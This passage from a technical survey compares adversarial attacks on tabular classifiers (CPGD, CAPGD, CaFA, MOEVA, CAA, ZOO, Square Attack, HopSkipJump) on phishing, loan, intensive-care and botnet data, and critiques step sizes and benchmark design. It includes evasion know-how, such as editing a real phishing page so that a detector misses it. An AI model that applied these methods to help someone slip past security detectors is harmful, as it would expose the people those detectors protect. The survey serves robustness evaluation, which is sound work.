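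Categorical features raise the same difficulty. A network usually receives the purpose of a loan as a one-hot encoding, a set of indicators in which "car" might be (1, 0, 0) and "holiday" (0, 1, 0). A gradient step might produce (0.9, 0.1, 0), which doesn't correspond to any purpose. Switching from car to holiday changes two indicators by 1 each, an L2 distance of √2, or about 1.41. That is almost three times the budget of 0.5 that Simonetto and colleagues use, so the scaling of the categories can determine whether an attacker can change them.

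PGD breaks relations between features because each entry of the gradient describes a change in one feature while the others stay fixed. It may lower the loan amount and raise the instalment because each change increases the loss. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web page on which all the links are empty, yet 20% of them lead to other sites. In the paper's test on a neural phishing detector, plain PGD fooled the network on every row, but only 0.3% of the altered rows satisfied the constraints derived from the data.

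### Constraints as penalties

Constrained projected gradient descent, or CPGD, adds the constraints to the loss. Each constraint ω becomes a penalty function that equals zero when the row satisfies ω and otherwise measures how far the row is from doing so. The attack then maximises

L(x) = classification loss(x, y) − Σ penalty(x, ω),

where the sum runs over all the constraints in Ω. A short set of rules, which Simonetto and colleagues list, translates any constraint into a penalty:

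| Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), with τ a tiny positive number |
| a = b | The absolute difference between a and b |
| A and B | The penalty for A plus the penalty for B |
| A or B | The smaller of the two penalties |

On the Lending Club data, for example, the term must be 36 or 60 months, and an applicant can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. The first half is an "or" between two equalities, the second half is an inequality, and an "and" joins them:

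penalty = min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open − total).

Suppose a gradient step leaves a row with a term of 41.7 months, 12 open accounts and 11 accounts in total. The term is 5.7 months from 36 and 18.3 months from 60, the two allowed values, and the open accounts exceed the total by 1, so the penalty is min(5.7, 18.3) + 1 = 6.7. Its gradient pushes the term down towards 36, the open accounts down and the total up, all at the same rate.

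The "or" makes the search harder, because the penalty for the term rises from 0 at 36 months to 12 at 48 months before it falls again. If an applicant at 36 months could get approved at 60, the penalty pushes the search back toward 36 until the term passes 48. The size of a penalty also depends on the feature's units. If PGD lowers the loan in the running example to 9,500 and leaves the instalment at 332.14, the penalty is 332.14 − 315.54 = 16.60, while a classification loss rarely exceeds a few units. The formula above gives every penalty a weight of 1, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues chose 0.1 when they ran CPGD in their own comparison.

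Such a sum is also an inconsistent loss in the sense of Tramèr and colleagues. With two classes, a cross-entropy above 0.69 means that the model has misclassified the row. A row with a loss of 0.8 and no penalty is therefore a successful attack with a score of 0.8. A row with a loss of 3 and a penalty of 2 is invalid but scores 1, so a perfect optimiser would return it instead of the valid row.

### CAPGD step by step

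Simonetto and colleagues suspected that CPGD failed because of its search. Its step sizes follow a fixed schedule whether or not the loss is rising, it doesn't check the constraints between iterations, and it always starts from the original row. CAPGD keeps the loss but changes all three. Algorithm 1 in the paper's appendix describes CAPGD reliably, but the running text reverses one of the conditions for shortening the step, and an earlier preprint by Simonetto and colleagues has a misprint in the momentum formula.

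The attack runs from two starting points, the original row and a random point within the budget. It uses the random start because every move from the original row that increases the loss may produce an invalid row. The initial step size η is 2ε, the full width of the permitted region, so a single step can take a row from one edge to the other.

After a plain first step, each iteration computes an ordinary gradient step and then blends it with the previous move:

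z = Proj( xₖ + η · ∇L(xₖ) ),

xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ + 0.75 · (z − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) ).

The second term in the second line is momentum, which damps sudden reversals. For example, suppose the last update raised scaled income from 0.10 to 0.20, and the new gradient step proposes 0.16. The blended update is 0.20 − 0.03 + 0.025 = 0.195, so income falls by only 0.005 instead of 0.04.

The attack then applies the repair operator. For each equation with a single feature on the left-hand side, such as "instalment = formula", the operator sets that feature to the value of the right-hand side if the row violates the equation. When a step lowers the loan to 9,500, for example, the operator sets the instalment to the correct value of 315.54. It preserves ranges, types and fixed features, but it doesn't enforce inequalities between features, so only the penalties discourage violations of those. The operator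 can also push a row slightly outside the budget, which the projection in the next iteration corrects.

The algorithm then compares L for the repaired row with the best value so far and keeps the better row. As printed, it returns only the best row. Since L is inconsistent, the search may pass through a valid adversarial example and return an invalid row with a higher L, which the evaluation counts as a correct classification. Testing every visited row for validity and misclassification would take little computation and could only lower the measured robust accuracy.

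At certain checkpoints the algorithm decides whether to halve η. It does so if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised L.
- The algorithm did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the best value of L has not improved since.

The gaps between checkpoints shrink during the search. With the ten iterations that Simonetto and colleagues use, the published formula puts checkpoints at iterations 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. No gap contains more than three updates, so a single failure lowers the success rate to 67% or less. In a run this short, the 75% rule therefore halves the step after any failed update. The exact threshold would matter only in longer runs.

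### Results on four datasets

The comparison covers five kinds of neural network and four datasets: phishing sites (URL), Lending Club loans (LCLD), survival in intensive care (WiDS) and botnet traffic (CTU). TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, RLN learns a separate regularisation coefficient for each weight, STG learns which features to switch off, and VIME first trains an encoder without labels. All attacks have an L2 budget of 0.5. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent on clean rows, then under CPGD, then under CAPGD.

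| Dataset | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 93.6 / 91.9 / 10.9 | 94.4 / 92.8 / 12.6 | 92.5 / 90.7 / 56.3 | 93.3 / 93.3 / 72.6 | 93.4 / 88.5 / 19.3 |
| LCLD | 69.5 / 69.5 / 27.1 | 68.3 / 68.3 / 0.2 | 67.0 / 67.0 / 2.6 | 66.4 / 66.4 / 55.5 | 67.4 / 67.4 / 6.3 |
| WiDS | 75.5 / 75.2 / 48.0 | 77.5 / 77.3 / 61.8 | 72.3 / 71.5 / 51.4 | 77.6 / 77.5 / 65.1 | 79.7 / 76.0 / 10.2 |
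| CTU | 95.3 / 95.3 / 95.3 | 97.8 / 97.8 / 97.8 | 95.1 / 95.1 / 95.1 | 95.3 / 95.3 / 95.3 | 96.1 / 96.1 / 96.1 |

On the phishing data, TabTransformer's accuracy is 81 points lower under CAPGD than under CPGD. Simonetto and colleagues also tried LowProFool, an older gradient attack that favours changes to unimportant features, and it lowered only one of the twenty accuracy figures, by 0.3 points. CAPGD flipped every row that either older attack flipped, plus another 6,597. STG has the highest accuracy under CAPGD on the first three datasets, but this doesn't show that it is the most robust of the five networks, because these figures are upper bounds and may be looser for some networks than for others.

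An ablation removes the parts of CAPGD one at a time. These four cases show how much the effect varies (robust accuracy in per cent, lower for a stronger attack):

| Dataset and network | Full CAPGD | No repair | No start from original row | No random start | No adaptive step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 10.9 | 10.9 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 27.1 | 38.3 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 44.4 |
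| LCLD, TabNet | 6.3 | 30.4 | 33.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 |
| WiDS, TabNet | 10.2 | 10.1 | 20.7 | 17.5 | 42.3 |

The repair operator makes a clear difference only on the loan data. This fits its design, because the loan data has equations, such as the one for the instalment, while the phishing data mostly has rules such as "the hostname is no longer than the URL", which the operator ignores. The adaptive step size matters most on the phishing and intensive-care data. The ablation does not show what momentum contributes, because none of the variants removes it.

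Ten iterations is a short search compared with attacks on image classifiers, where some defences failed only after hundreds. Simonetto and colleagues tested longer runs only in combination with a genetic search, which followed the gradient attack to find adversarial examples it had missed. In that setting, going from 10 to 100 gradient iterations lowered robust accuracy by less than 4 percentage points in all twenty cases. The drop could be larger when CAPGD is used alone.

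### Steps too short to reach the edge

CPGD's poor results have a partial explanation in its step sizes. At iteration k of K, the published schedule sets

ηₖ = ε · 10^−(1 + ⌊k / ⌊K/7⌋⌋),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The idea is to run through seven step sizes, each a tenth of the one before. With K = 10, however, ⌊K/7⌋ is 1, so the step shrinks tenfold at every iteration: 0.1ε, 0.01ε, 0.001ε and so on. If each step has length ηₖ, as in standard L2 PGD, all ten together cover about 0.11ε. The search never gets more than a ninth of the way to the edge of the budget, apart from any changes made by repairs. With 100 iterations, the same schedule would begin with 14 steps of 0.1ε, enough to reach the edge. So part of the gap between CPGD and CAPGD probably comes from running CPGD for too few iterations, and the penalties deserve less of the blame than the table suggests.

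Rajhans and Khawarey ran into a simpler version of the same problem in July 2026. They attacked a small neural network that detects intrusions in UNSW-NB15, a set of labelled network connections, and compared PGD with the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. FGSM takes a single step of full length:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(x, y) ).

Their measure is the Robustness Index, the average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations, so a lower index means a stronger attack. PGD with ten steps of 0.01 left an index of 0.761, and FGSM left 0.713. An iterative attack that loses to a single step is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. Rajhans and Khawarey therefore varied the step size and kept the number of steps at ten:

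| Attack | Step size | Farthest it can move a feature | Robustness Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.50, cut to ε | 0.679 |
| PGD | 0.10 | 1.00, cut to ε | 0.674 |
| FGSM | ε | ε | 0.713 |

The third column explains the result. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.10, which is less than six of the experiment's ten budgets. At a budget of 0.30, PGD searches only within 0.10 of the original row, while FGSM moves straight to 0.30. PGD beats FGSM once its steps are long enough to reach the limit of every budget.

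*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* instead attributes the result to the projection, which it says holds PGD back at small budgets by clipping its steps. But clipping does no harm there, because it leaves a feature at the edge of the allowed range, where FGSM would put it. At ε = 0.30, ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, a third of the budget, and not the whole budget as the paper says. The paper also describes the effect as specific to standardised tabular data, but PGD with steps this short would have the same problem on any kind of data.

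Rajhans and Khawarey recommend a step of ε/n for n steps, recomputed for each budget. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), which compares gradient attacks on eleven tabular datasets, already uses this rule, with ten steps of ε/10. The rule fixes the worst of the problem, but a feature that starts at its original value reaches the edge of the allowed region only if its gradient keeps the same sign for all ten steps. A single reversal leaves it at 0.8ε. PGD in *TabAttackBench* also starts from a random point, so about half the features will start on the wrong side of their original value, where ten steps of ε/10 can't reach the favourable edge. Crossing the whole region takes a total of 2ε, which at ε = 0.30 means ten steps of at least 0.06. CAPGD's initial step of 2ε covers that distance in one step.

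The Robustness Index levels off between step sizes of 0.05 and 0.10, but the ablation didn't include more steps or restarts, so 0.674 is still an upper bound. The attack also ignored feature constraints, so some of its supposedly adversarial rows describe traffic that no real connection could produce.

### Constraints that defeat the gradient

CAPGD failed against all five networks on CTU, and step size can't explain that result. CTU has 756 features and 360 constraints, compared with 14 constraints for the phishing data and 10 for the loans. Simonetto and colleagues divided the CTU constraints into four groups. One equation over 90 features balances the counts of packets sent, and another does the same for packets received. A further 34 constraints cap the average packet size at 1,500 bytes. The other 324 order related statistics, for example by requiring a minimum to be no larger than the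 matching maximum.

Removing any one group of constraints left CAPGD's results unchanged. Keeping only the limits on packet size reduced accuracy to 0.0% for VIME and 31.4% for TabNet. The number of constraints also mattered, since breaking a single ordering among hundreds is enough to make the attack fail. TabNet's accuracy was 43.0% with only a random tenth of the ordering rules and 84.5% with half of them.

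The two equations are difficult for a different reason. Each sets one sum of features equal to another, but the repair operator, as published, acts only on equations with a single feature on the left. The attack must therefore rely on the penalty, which is zero only when the two sums match exactly. Gradient steps will bring the sums close together and then overshoot. Someone who understood the data could solve this by hand, calculating one packet count in each equation from the others.

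TabNet keeps 96.1% accuracy on CTU under CAPGD because the attack's search fails. The genetic search MOEVA reduces the same network's accuracy to 0.0% under the full set of constraints.

### CaFA: search first, then project

CaFA, a system by Ben-Tov and colleagues, derives relations between features from the training data, whereas CPGD and CAPGD need someone with knowledge of the field to write the constraints down. CaFA first searches without enforcing these relations, then moves the result to the nearest row it can find that satisfies them.

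The relations are denial constraints, each of which lists comparisons between two rows that can't all be true at once. For loans, one constraint might forbid two applications with the same rate and term if the smaller loan has an equal or larger instalment. When checked against the original application for 10,000, a loan of 9,500 with an instalment of 332.14 would break this constraint. An instalment of 320 would pass, although the formula gives 315.54. Mined constraints like this capture the direction of a relation better than its exact form.

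The FastADC algorithm finds the constraints and tolerates a violation rate of up to 1%, so that a few odd records don't eliminate a useful rule. Ben-Tov and colleagues keep the 5,000 highest-ranked constraints. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, 88.3% of genuine test rows satisfied all of them. When the researchers broke known rules in those rows, the constraints caught 75.1% of the violations. An older method, which produced 51,000 constraints, accepted 99.1% of genuine rows but caught only 7.9% of violations.

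The search algorithm is TabPGD, which adapts PGD to mixed features. Each step moves a numerical feature by α times its range, and the total change is limited to 1/30 of that range. After every step, TabPGD rounds integer features. For categorical features, it sums each indicator's gradient over all iterations so far and selects the category with the largest total, so if the gradients consistently favor a 60-month term, the attack can eventually switch to it in one jump. The limit applies only to ordered features and does not restrict category changes, which makes the budget hard to compare with CAPGD's L2 budget. The default of 100 steps of ε/100 from a random start also has the shortfall described above for *TabAttackBench*.

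An optional extension, CWL0, reduces the number of altered features. It runs TabPGD repeatedly, each time freezing the feature that contributed least, as measured by the gradient times the change, divided by the feature's range.

For the last stage, CaFA uses Z3, a program that solves logical constraints. It releases the features that the fewest constraints bind, keeps the rest fixed, and asks Z3 for values that satisfy everything. A binary search finds the smallest number of features that it has to release. Z3 knows nothing about the classifier, so the projection can undo the misclassification. The results on the phishing network show the exchange, as averages over three runs of 1,000 rows:

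| Attack | Misclassified | Satisfies constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| PGD, then projection | 95.8% | 6.5% | 2.3% |
| CPGD | 99.4% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| TabPGD | 99.8% | 19.4% | 19.3% |
| TabPGD, then projection | 78.5% | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| TabPGD with CWL0 | 94.0% | 49.6% | 47.4% |
| TabPGD with CWL0, then projection | 63.5% | 93.3% | 58.5% |

Projection lowers TabPGD's misclassification rate by about 21 points and raises its validity rate by nearly 70. It does little for plain PGD, whose rows are too far from anything valid for Z3 to repair. Perhaps the most useful result is that almost half the rows from CWL0 without projection satisfy the mined constraints, even though the attack doesn't use them, because changing two features disturbs fewer relations than changing five or six.

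The gap between CaFA and the older attacks is probably smaller than the table suggests. PGD and CPGD ran with a budget of 100 and a step size of 1, while TabPGD was limited to 1/30 of each feature's range. A larger budget makes it easier to fool the network but also moves rows further from valid data. Ben-Tov and colleagues say they chose every attack's settings to maximise valid successes, but a matched budget would still have made a cleaner test. The advantage was also smaller on census records, where TabPGD with projection succeeded on 32.5% of rows and CPGD on 25.4%. Neither paper compares CaFA with CAPGD directly, so there isn't enough evidence to rank them.

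The success rate also depends on how strict the constraints are. On the bank data, CaFA succeeded on about 78% of rows under a loose set of mined constraints, and on about 30% under the set that best balanced accepting genuine rows with rejecting invalid ones. A rate of valid successes is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the constraints used.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then checked whether rows that satisfy the mined constraints are possible in practice. They collected 11 real phishing sites that their network had detected, ran the attacks on the sites' features, and tried to edit the pages to match. In one case, the attack required a URL with one more character and one fewer digit, and a function that opens an email. They put the function in code that never runs. The edited page looked the same and evaded the detector.

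Their best result was about 55% of the sites, and the mined constraints didn't improve on the version that only kept the number of changes small. The miner had found coarse rules, such as that a URL can't contain more digits than characters, but missed finer ones about the shares of different kinds of link. To keep the running time manageable, it compared each feature only with the same feature in another row, so it couldn't express a sum directly. To test the miner, the researchers had written one such rule by hand, which says that the shares of empty and external links can't add up to more than 1 and holds for 99.9% of the pages in the dataset.

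## Attacks that need only the model's outputs

PGD, CAPGD and CaFA take gradients through a neural network, so they can't run unmodified on a random forest or XGBoost. An attack that only submits rows and reads the model's outputs can run unchanged on trees and networks, so it is well suited to comparing model families. For example, *Boundary on the Table* (2025) presents a label-only attack for mixed tabular features and runs it on tree-based and transformer-based models.

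These attacks also don't need to handle preprocessing separately. If the lender rounds incomes, it rounds those in the attacker's rows too, so a search that happens to try 44,600 will find the approval that plain PGD missed.

Running the same attack on two models doesn't test them equally hard, though. An output-only attack ignores a network's gradients, so it may give a looser upper bound than CAPGD would. Some output-only attacks estimate gradients from small probes, and these can fail on trees.

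### MOEVA

MOEVA, the Multi-Objective Evolutionary Adversarial Attack, comes from the same work as CPGD, *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021), and works on both neural networks and shallow models such as random forests. It keeps a population of altered versions of the original row x₀ and tries to minimise three quantities for each candidate x:

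- the probability that the model gives to the correct class y
- the distance ‖x − x₀‖
- the total constraint violation, Σ penalty(x, ω)

MOEVA creates new candidates by crossover and mutation. Crossover combines the features of two existing candidates, so an application with a higher income and one with a 60-month term can produce a row that has both. Mutation changes some features at random. Neither operation needs a gradient, so a constraint that gradient search can't handle doesn't by itself stop MOEVA.

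MOEVA then decides which candidates survive. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three quantities and better on at least one. Suppose the lender's model should reject an application, the distance budget is 0.5, and the population contains these four rows:

| Candidate | P(reject) | Distance | Violation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0 | Valid adversarial example |
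| B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 | Too far from the original |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 16.60 | Wrong instalment |
| D | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0 | Still rejected |

A dominates D, so D is discarded first. None of A, B and C dominates another, because each is better than the other two on at least one quantity. Keeping the quantities separate avoids the weighting problem in CPGD, where a violation measured in currency can outweigh the classification loss.

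It may also make MOEVA discard A, the only success, if the population has room for only two of these rows. Simonetto and colleagues think this happened on the loan data, where TabTransformer's robust accuracy rose from 7.9% to 10.5% when the search ran for 1,000 generations instead of 100. With a population ten times larger, the success rate kept rising with the number of generations, but the attack took 3.4 times as long. Storing every valid adversarial example as soon as it appears would fix the problem with less computation.

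The published settings use 100 generations of 100 new candidates each, or about 10,000 queries per attacked row. That many queries is practical for an evaluator who has the model on a local machine, but hardly for a loan applicant who would have to submit a form for each one.

### BF* and CAA

BF* treats the attack as a graph search. Each node is a version of the row, and each edge is one permitted change with a cost. The search explores the most promising nodes first. In Simonetto and colleagues' experiments, BF* divides each numerical feature into 150 bins and runs for at most 100 iterations, and it doesn't support relations between features.

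The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) combines CAPGD with MOEVA. It sets aside the rows that the model already misclassifies and runs CAPGD on the rest. When CAPGD finds a valid adversarial example within the budget, CAA records the success and drops that row. To save time, it then runs MOEVA, the slower attack, only on the remaining rows.

CAA saves more time over MOEVA when CAPGD leaves fewer rows for MOEVA to attack. On the loan data, CAPGD defeats RLN on nearly every row, and CAA takes 10 seconds, compared with 50 for MOEVA. CAA was faster than MOEVA for all fifteen networks on the phishing, loan and intensive-care data. On the CTU botnet data, CAPGD never succeeds, so CAA has to run both attacks on every row. Simonetto and colleagues put this overhead at under 14%, but it ranges from 8% to 16% when calculated from their published times.

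The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under BF*, then MOEVA, then CAA, with the same L2 budget of 0.5 as before:

| Dataset | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 93.2 / 18.2 / 8.9 | 93.8 / 23.6 / 10.8 | 92.2 / 56.5 / 49.5 | 93.2 / 58.2 / 58.0 | 90.9 / 17.5 / 11.0 |
| LCLD | 61.1 / 10.7 / 7.9 | 38.9 / 0.8 / 0.0 | 52.6 / 24.1 / 2.4 | 53.0 / 55.4 / 53.6 | 49.0 / 0.8 / 0.4 |
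| WiDS | 67.7 / 59.2 / 45.9 | 77.0 / 67.7 / 60.9 | 71.2 / 59.4 / 50.3 | 77.5 / 68.8 / 63.8 | 73.1 / 13.9 / 5.3 |

CAA produces the lowest accuracy in every case except STG on the loan data, where BF* brings it 0.6 points lower. Otherwise, BF*'s results don't justify its running time. Against TabNet on the intensive-care data, it ran for almost three hours and left accuracy at 73.1%, while CAA reduced accuracy to 5.3% in 25 seconds.

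The results for MOEVA alone matter more for comparing model families. CAPGD alone was stronger than MOEVA alone in ten of these fifteen cases, including all five on the intensive-care data. For VIME on the loan data, MOEVA reduced accuracy to 24.1%, while CAPGD reduced it to 2.6%. An evaluator who ran only MOEVA on that network and on a random forest, in order to treat them equally, would overestimate the network's robust accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Using CAA removes that error for the network, but CAPGD has no useful gradient on a tree ensemble, so CAA amounts to MOEVA there.

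### The botnet detectors

The order reverses on CTU. CAPGD left all five networks at their clean accuracy of 95% to 98%, but MOEVA, with the same budget and constraints, reduced TabNet from 96.1% to 0.0% and VIME from 95.1% to 40.8%.

One likely reason is that the original row satisfies all 360 constraints, and MOEVA can change a few features and keep the offspring that remain valid, whereas CAPGD changes many features at once and then has to restore every relation it has broken. BF* does not support relations but still reduced TabNet to 13.0%, which also suggests that small edits to a few features can be enough.

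A longer search changed the results again. Simonetto and colleagues varied the number of MOEVA generations inside CAA and kept everything else fixed:

| Generations | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95.3 | 95.8 | 76.0 | 95.3 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 95.3 | 94.0 | 40.8 | 95.3 | 0.0 |
| 200 | 95.3 | 24.1 | 6.0 | 95.3 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 95.3 | 0.0 |

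At the attack's default of 100 generations, RLN looked about as robust as TabTransformer and STG. Doubling the number of generations lowered RLN's robust accuracy by 70 points, and at 1,000 generations it was zero.

More gradient steps made no difference on this dataset, and a larger perturbation budget made little difference. With ε raised from 0.5 to 5 and the search still at 100 generations, RLN stayed at 94.0% and VIME fell only to 34.0%. These two networks had resisted the attack because the search was too short.

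It is still unclear whether TabTransformer and STG are robust or whether an even longer search would fool them. An attacker can change only 432 of the 756 features, and a network that relied on the other 324 would be hard to fool by any method. A quick way to look for adversarial examples that the search has missed would be to copy the changeable features of harmless traffic into botnet rows and keep only the valid results.

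The default search is too short elsewhere as well. In Simonetto and colleagues' table, accuracy drops between 100 and 1,000 generations in 13 of 20 cases, although they say that longer searches reduced it in only 4. Some of the drops are tiny, but on the phishing data TabNet's accuracy fell from 11.0% to 0.3% and STG's from 58.0% to 43.7%.

### ZOO, Square Attack and HopSkipJump

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, estimates the gradient that it can't compute. In the version that Rajhans and Khawarev use, the attacker raises one feature j by a small amount δⱼ and measures how much the loss changes:

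ĝⱼ = ( L(x + δⱼeⱼ, y) − L(x, y) ) / δⱼ,

where eⱼ is the vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. One estimate over d features takes d + 1 queries, and the attack then steps according to the signs, as PGD does. On a tree ensemble, most small probes cross no threshold and return exactly zero.

Square Attack is a random search that changes a randomly chosen group of features, keeps the change if the loss rises, and tries again. In an image the group is a square patch of pixels, which gives the attack its name. The L∞ version makes changes as large as the budget allows, so it can cross a threshold much too far away for a small probe to reach. The attack needs the model's scores, because the label alone wouldn't show whether the loss has risen.

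HopSkipJump needs only the predicted label. It starts from a row that the model already classifies as the attacker wants, such as an approved application, and uses binary search to find where the decision changes on the line between that row and the original. The attack then tries small random changes around this point, checks which ones lead to approval, and averages them into a direction for the next move. Each query returns only a yes or a no, so estimating the direction well takes many queries.

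### Three attacks on the same trees

Rajhans and Khawarev ran all three attacks on random forests and XGBoost models trained on four security datasets: phishing pages, UNSW-NB15 network connections, NF-ToN-IoT traffic from connected devices, and HIKARI-2021 encrypted traffic. They again measured the Robustness Index, which is accuracy averaged over L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations. An index of 0.5 could mean 50% accuracy at every budget, or almost perfect accuracy up to a budget of 0.15 and zero accuracy beyond it, so the curve of accuracy against budget is more informative than the index.

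| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
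| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

On every dataset, XGBoost looks far more robust under ZOO than under Square Attack. The gap persisted when Rajhans and Khawarev repeated the experiment with five random seeds, averaging between 0.534 and 0.575 on each of the four datasets, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035.

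The choice of attack changes which tree ensemble looks safer. On phishing pages, XGBoost does better than the random forest under ZOO but worse by 0.43 under Square Attack. On UNSW-NB15, the forest does better than XGBoost under HopSkipJump but worse under Square Attack. If the attack can change the order of two tree ensembles, there is little reason to trust a ranking of trees against networks based on a single attack.

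Rajhans and Khawarev then tested whether ZOO simply needed more queries. They varied the share of features it probed from 12% to 100% and, in a separate test, the number of steps from 20 to 200. On the phishing data, XGBoost's index stayed at 0.970 in the first test and 0.920 in the second. The random forest's index fell slightly, from 0.957 to 0.926 in the first test and from 0.843 to 0.820 in the second. On UNSW-NB15, probing more features lowered XGBoost's index from 0.964 to 0.852, still far above the 0.299 under Square Attack.

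Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that ZOO's failure is intrinsic to XGBoost's piecewise-constant output. Their ablation supports a narrower claim, because it varied the number of probes but not their width. A wider probe would cross more thresholds and might recover a usable direction. ZOO also made some progress against a random forest, which is piecewise constant too. They attribute this to the smoothing effect of averaging, but the forests also had deeper trees, with up to 12 levels on the phishing data against XGBoost's 6, so more thresholds may have been close to each row.

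### Unequal budgets and small samples

The three attacks didn't have equal query budgets. Square Attack had 150 queries per row, while ZOO had 20 steps of d + 1 queries, or 980 per row on the phishing data, which has 48 features. The mismatch favoured ZOO, so it can't explain why ZOO did worse, and a longer run of Square Attack could only have widened the gap.

HopSkipJump is harder to judge because it ran for only 8 iterations with 20 samples each, which is short for an attack that gets one bit of information per query. Rajhans and Khawarev suggest that it falls behind Square Attack as the number of features grows. On XGBoost, the gap between the two attacks is 0.06 on the dataset with the fewest features (10) and 0.46 on the one with the most (83), which fits their suggestion. Between those extremes, however, the gap is 0.51 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.29 on the phishing data, which has more features.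 The datasets differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of feature count.

The samples were also small, with 300 rows for ZOO and Square Attack and 120 for HopSkipJump. At an accuracy of 50%, sampling error alone gives a 95% margin of about 6 percentage points with 300 rows and 9 points with 120. The gap between ZOO and Square Attack is far too large to be explained by sampling error, but the difference of 0.012 between HopSkipJump and Square Attack on the phishing forest could be.

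The same study attacked its neural network only with FGSM and PGD, so none of its attacks ran on both trees and networks. The stated reason was that white-box attacks are strictly stronger when gradients are available, but MOEVA's results on CTU are a counterexample.

### A shift of 0.3 standard deviations

None of these attacks enforced feature constraints, which affects the phishing results most. Rajhans and Khawarev describe the 48 phishing features as binary or ternary, though they also mention some with a wide range of values. If a feature equals 1 on a share p of pages and 0 on the rest, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is at most 0.5. The largest budget, 0.3 standard deviations, therefore changes it by at most 0.15. A feature that records whether a page has a pop-up window must be 0 or 1, so a value of 0.15 doesn't describe a possible page, and rounding it restores the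 original value.

A ternary feature with values −1, 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 1, so the budget allows a shift of at most 0.3, which again rounds back to the original value. If every feature were of these two kinds, no valid change would fit within the budget, and XGBoost's true robust accuracy against real pages would equal its clean accuracy of 98.1%. Features with a wider range can leave room for valid changes. If URL lengths had a standard deviation of 30 characters, the budget would allow 9 more characters, which a phisher could easily add.

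Part of the measured vulnerability may come from where the training software places its thresholds. To separate pages where a feature is 0 from pages where it is 1, a tree can put the threshold anywhere in between, and every choice classifies real pages identically. A shift of 0.15 can cross a threshold at or just below 1, but not one at 0.5. Random forest software commonly uses the midpoint, while XGBoost's histogram method can use an observed value. This could explain some of the gap between the forest's 0.793 and XGBoost's 0.362 on the phishing data. The published experiments can't separate this effect from weaknesses that a real page could exploit.

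Because the constraints are missing, the index values are upper bounds only for an attacker who may submit impossible rows, though Rajhans and Khawarev call them conservative upper bounds for a realistic attacker. A successful attack with an impossible row doesn't show that the model is vulnerable to a possible row, so the true robust accuracy under constraints could be higher than measured. It could also be lower, because the searches were short.

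AURORA, the testing tool by Silva and colleagues, offers constrained versions of four attacks. After the perturbation, these versions round integer features and keep only the largest indicator in each category. This repair makes the feature types valid, but on the binary phishing features it would undo every change this budget allows. It also does not enforce relations between features, whereas MOEVA accounts for them throughout its search.

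The queries may need to be valid as well as the final row. In their 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues describe a system that quarantines any row that violates a constraint and returns a rejection. If the lender used such a system, a ZOO probe that changed the loan amount but not the instalment would return a rejection regardless of the model's prediction. The attacker would learn nothing about the model from that query, and would have to recompute the instalment before every probe.

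## Attacking tree ensembles: exact search, leaf-by-leaf search and PGD on a surrogate

Someone evaluating a tree ensemble usually has the model file, which lists every threshold and leaf value. Attacks that use this file can find smaller adversarial changes than HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's outputs, and some can prove that no smaller change exists. PGD needs a smooth surrogate for the ensemble.

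### Constant predictions and zero gradients

Take an ensemble of two trees, each with a single test:

- Tree 1 gives +1.0 if x₁ is under 0.40, and −0.8 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives +0.5 if x₂ is over 0.60, and −0.6 otherwise.

The ensemble adds the two values and approves the row if the total is positive. The two thresholds divide the input space into four regions, and the total is constant inside each:

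| Region | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ < 0.40, x₂ > 0.60 | +1.0 | +0.5 | 1.5 | Approve |
| x₁ < 0.40, x₂ ≤ 0.60 | +1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 | Approve |
| x₁ ≥ 0.40, x₂ > 0.60 | −0.8 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Reject |
| x₁ ≥ 0.40, x₂ ≤ 0.60 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −1.4 | Reject |

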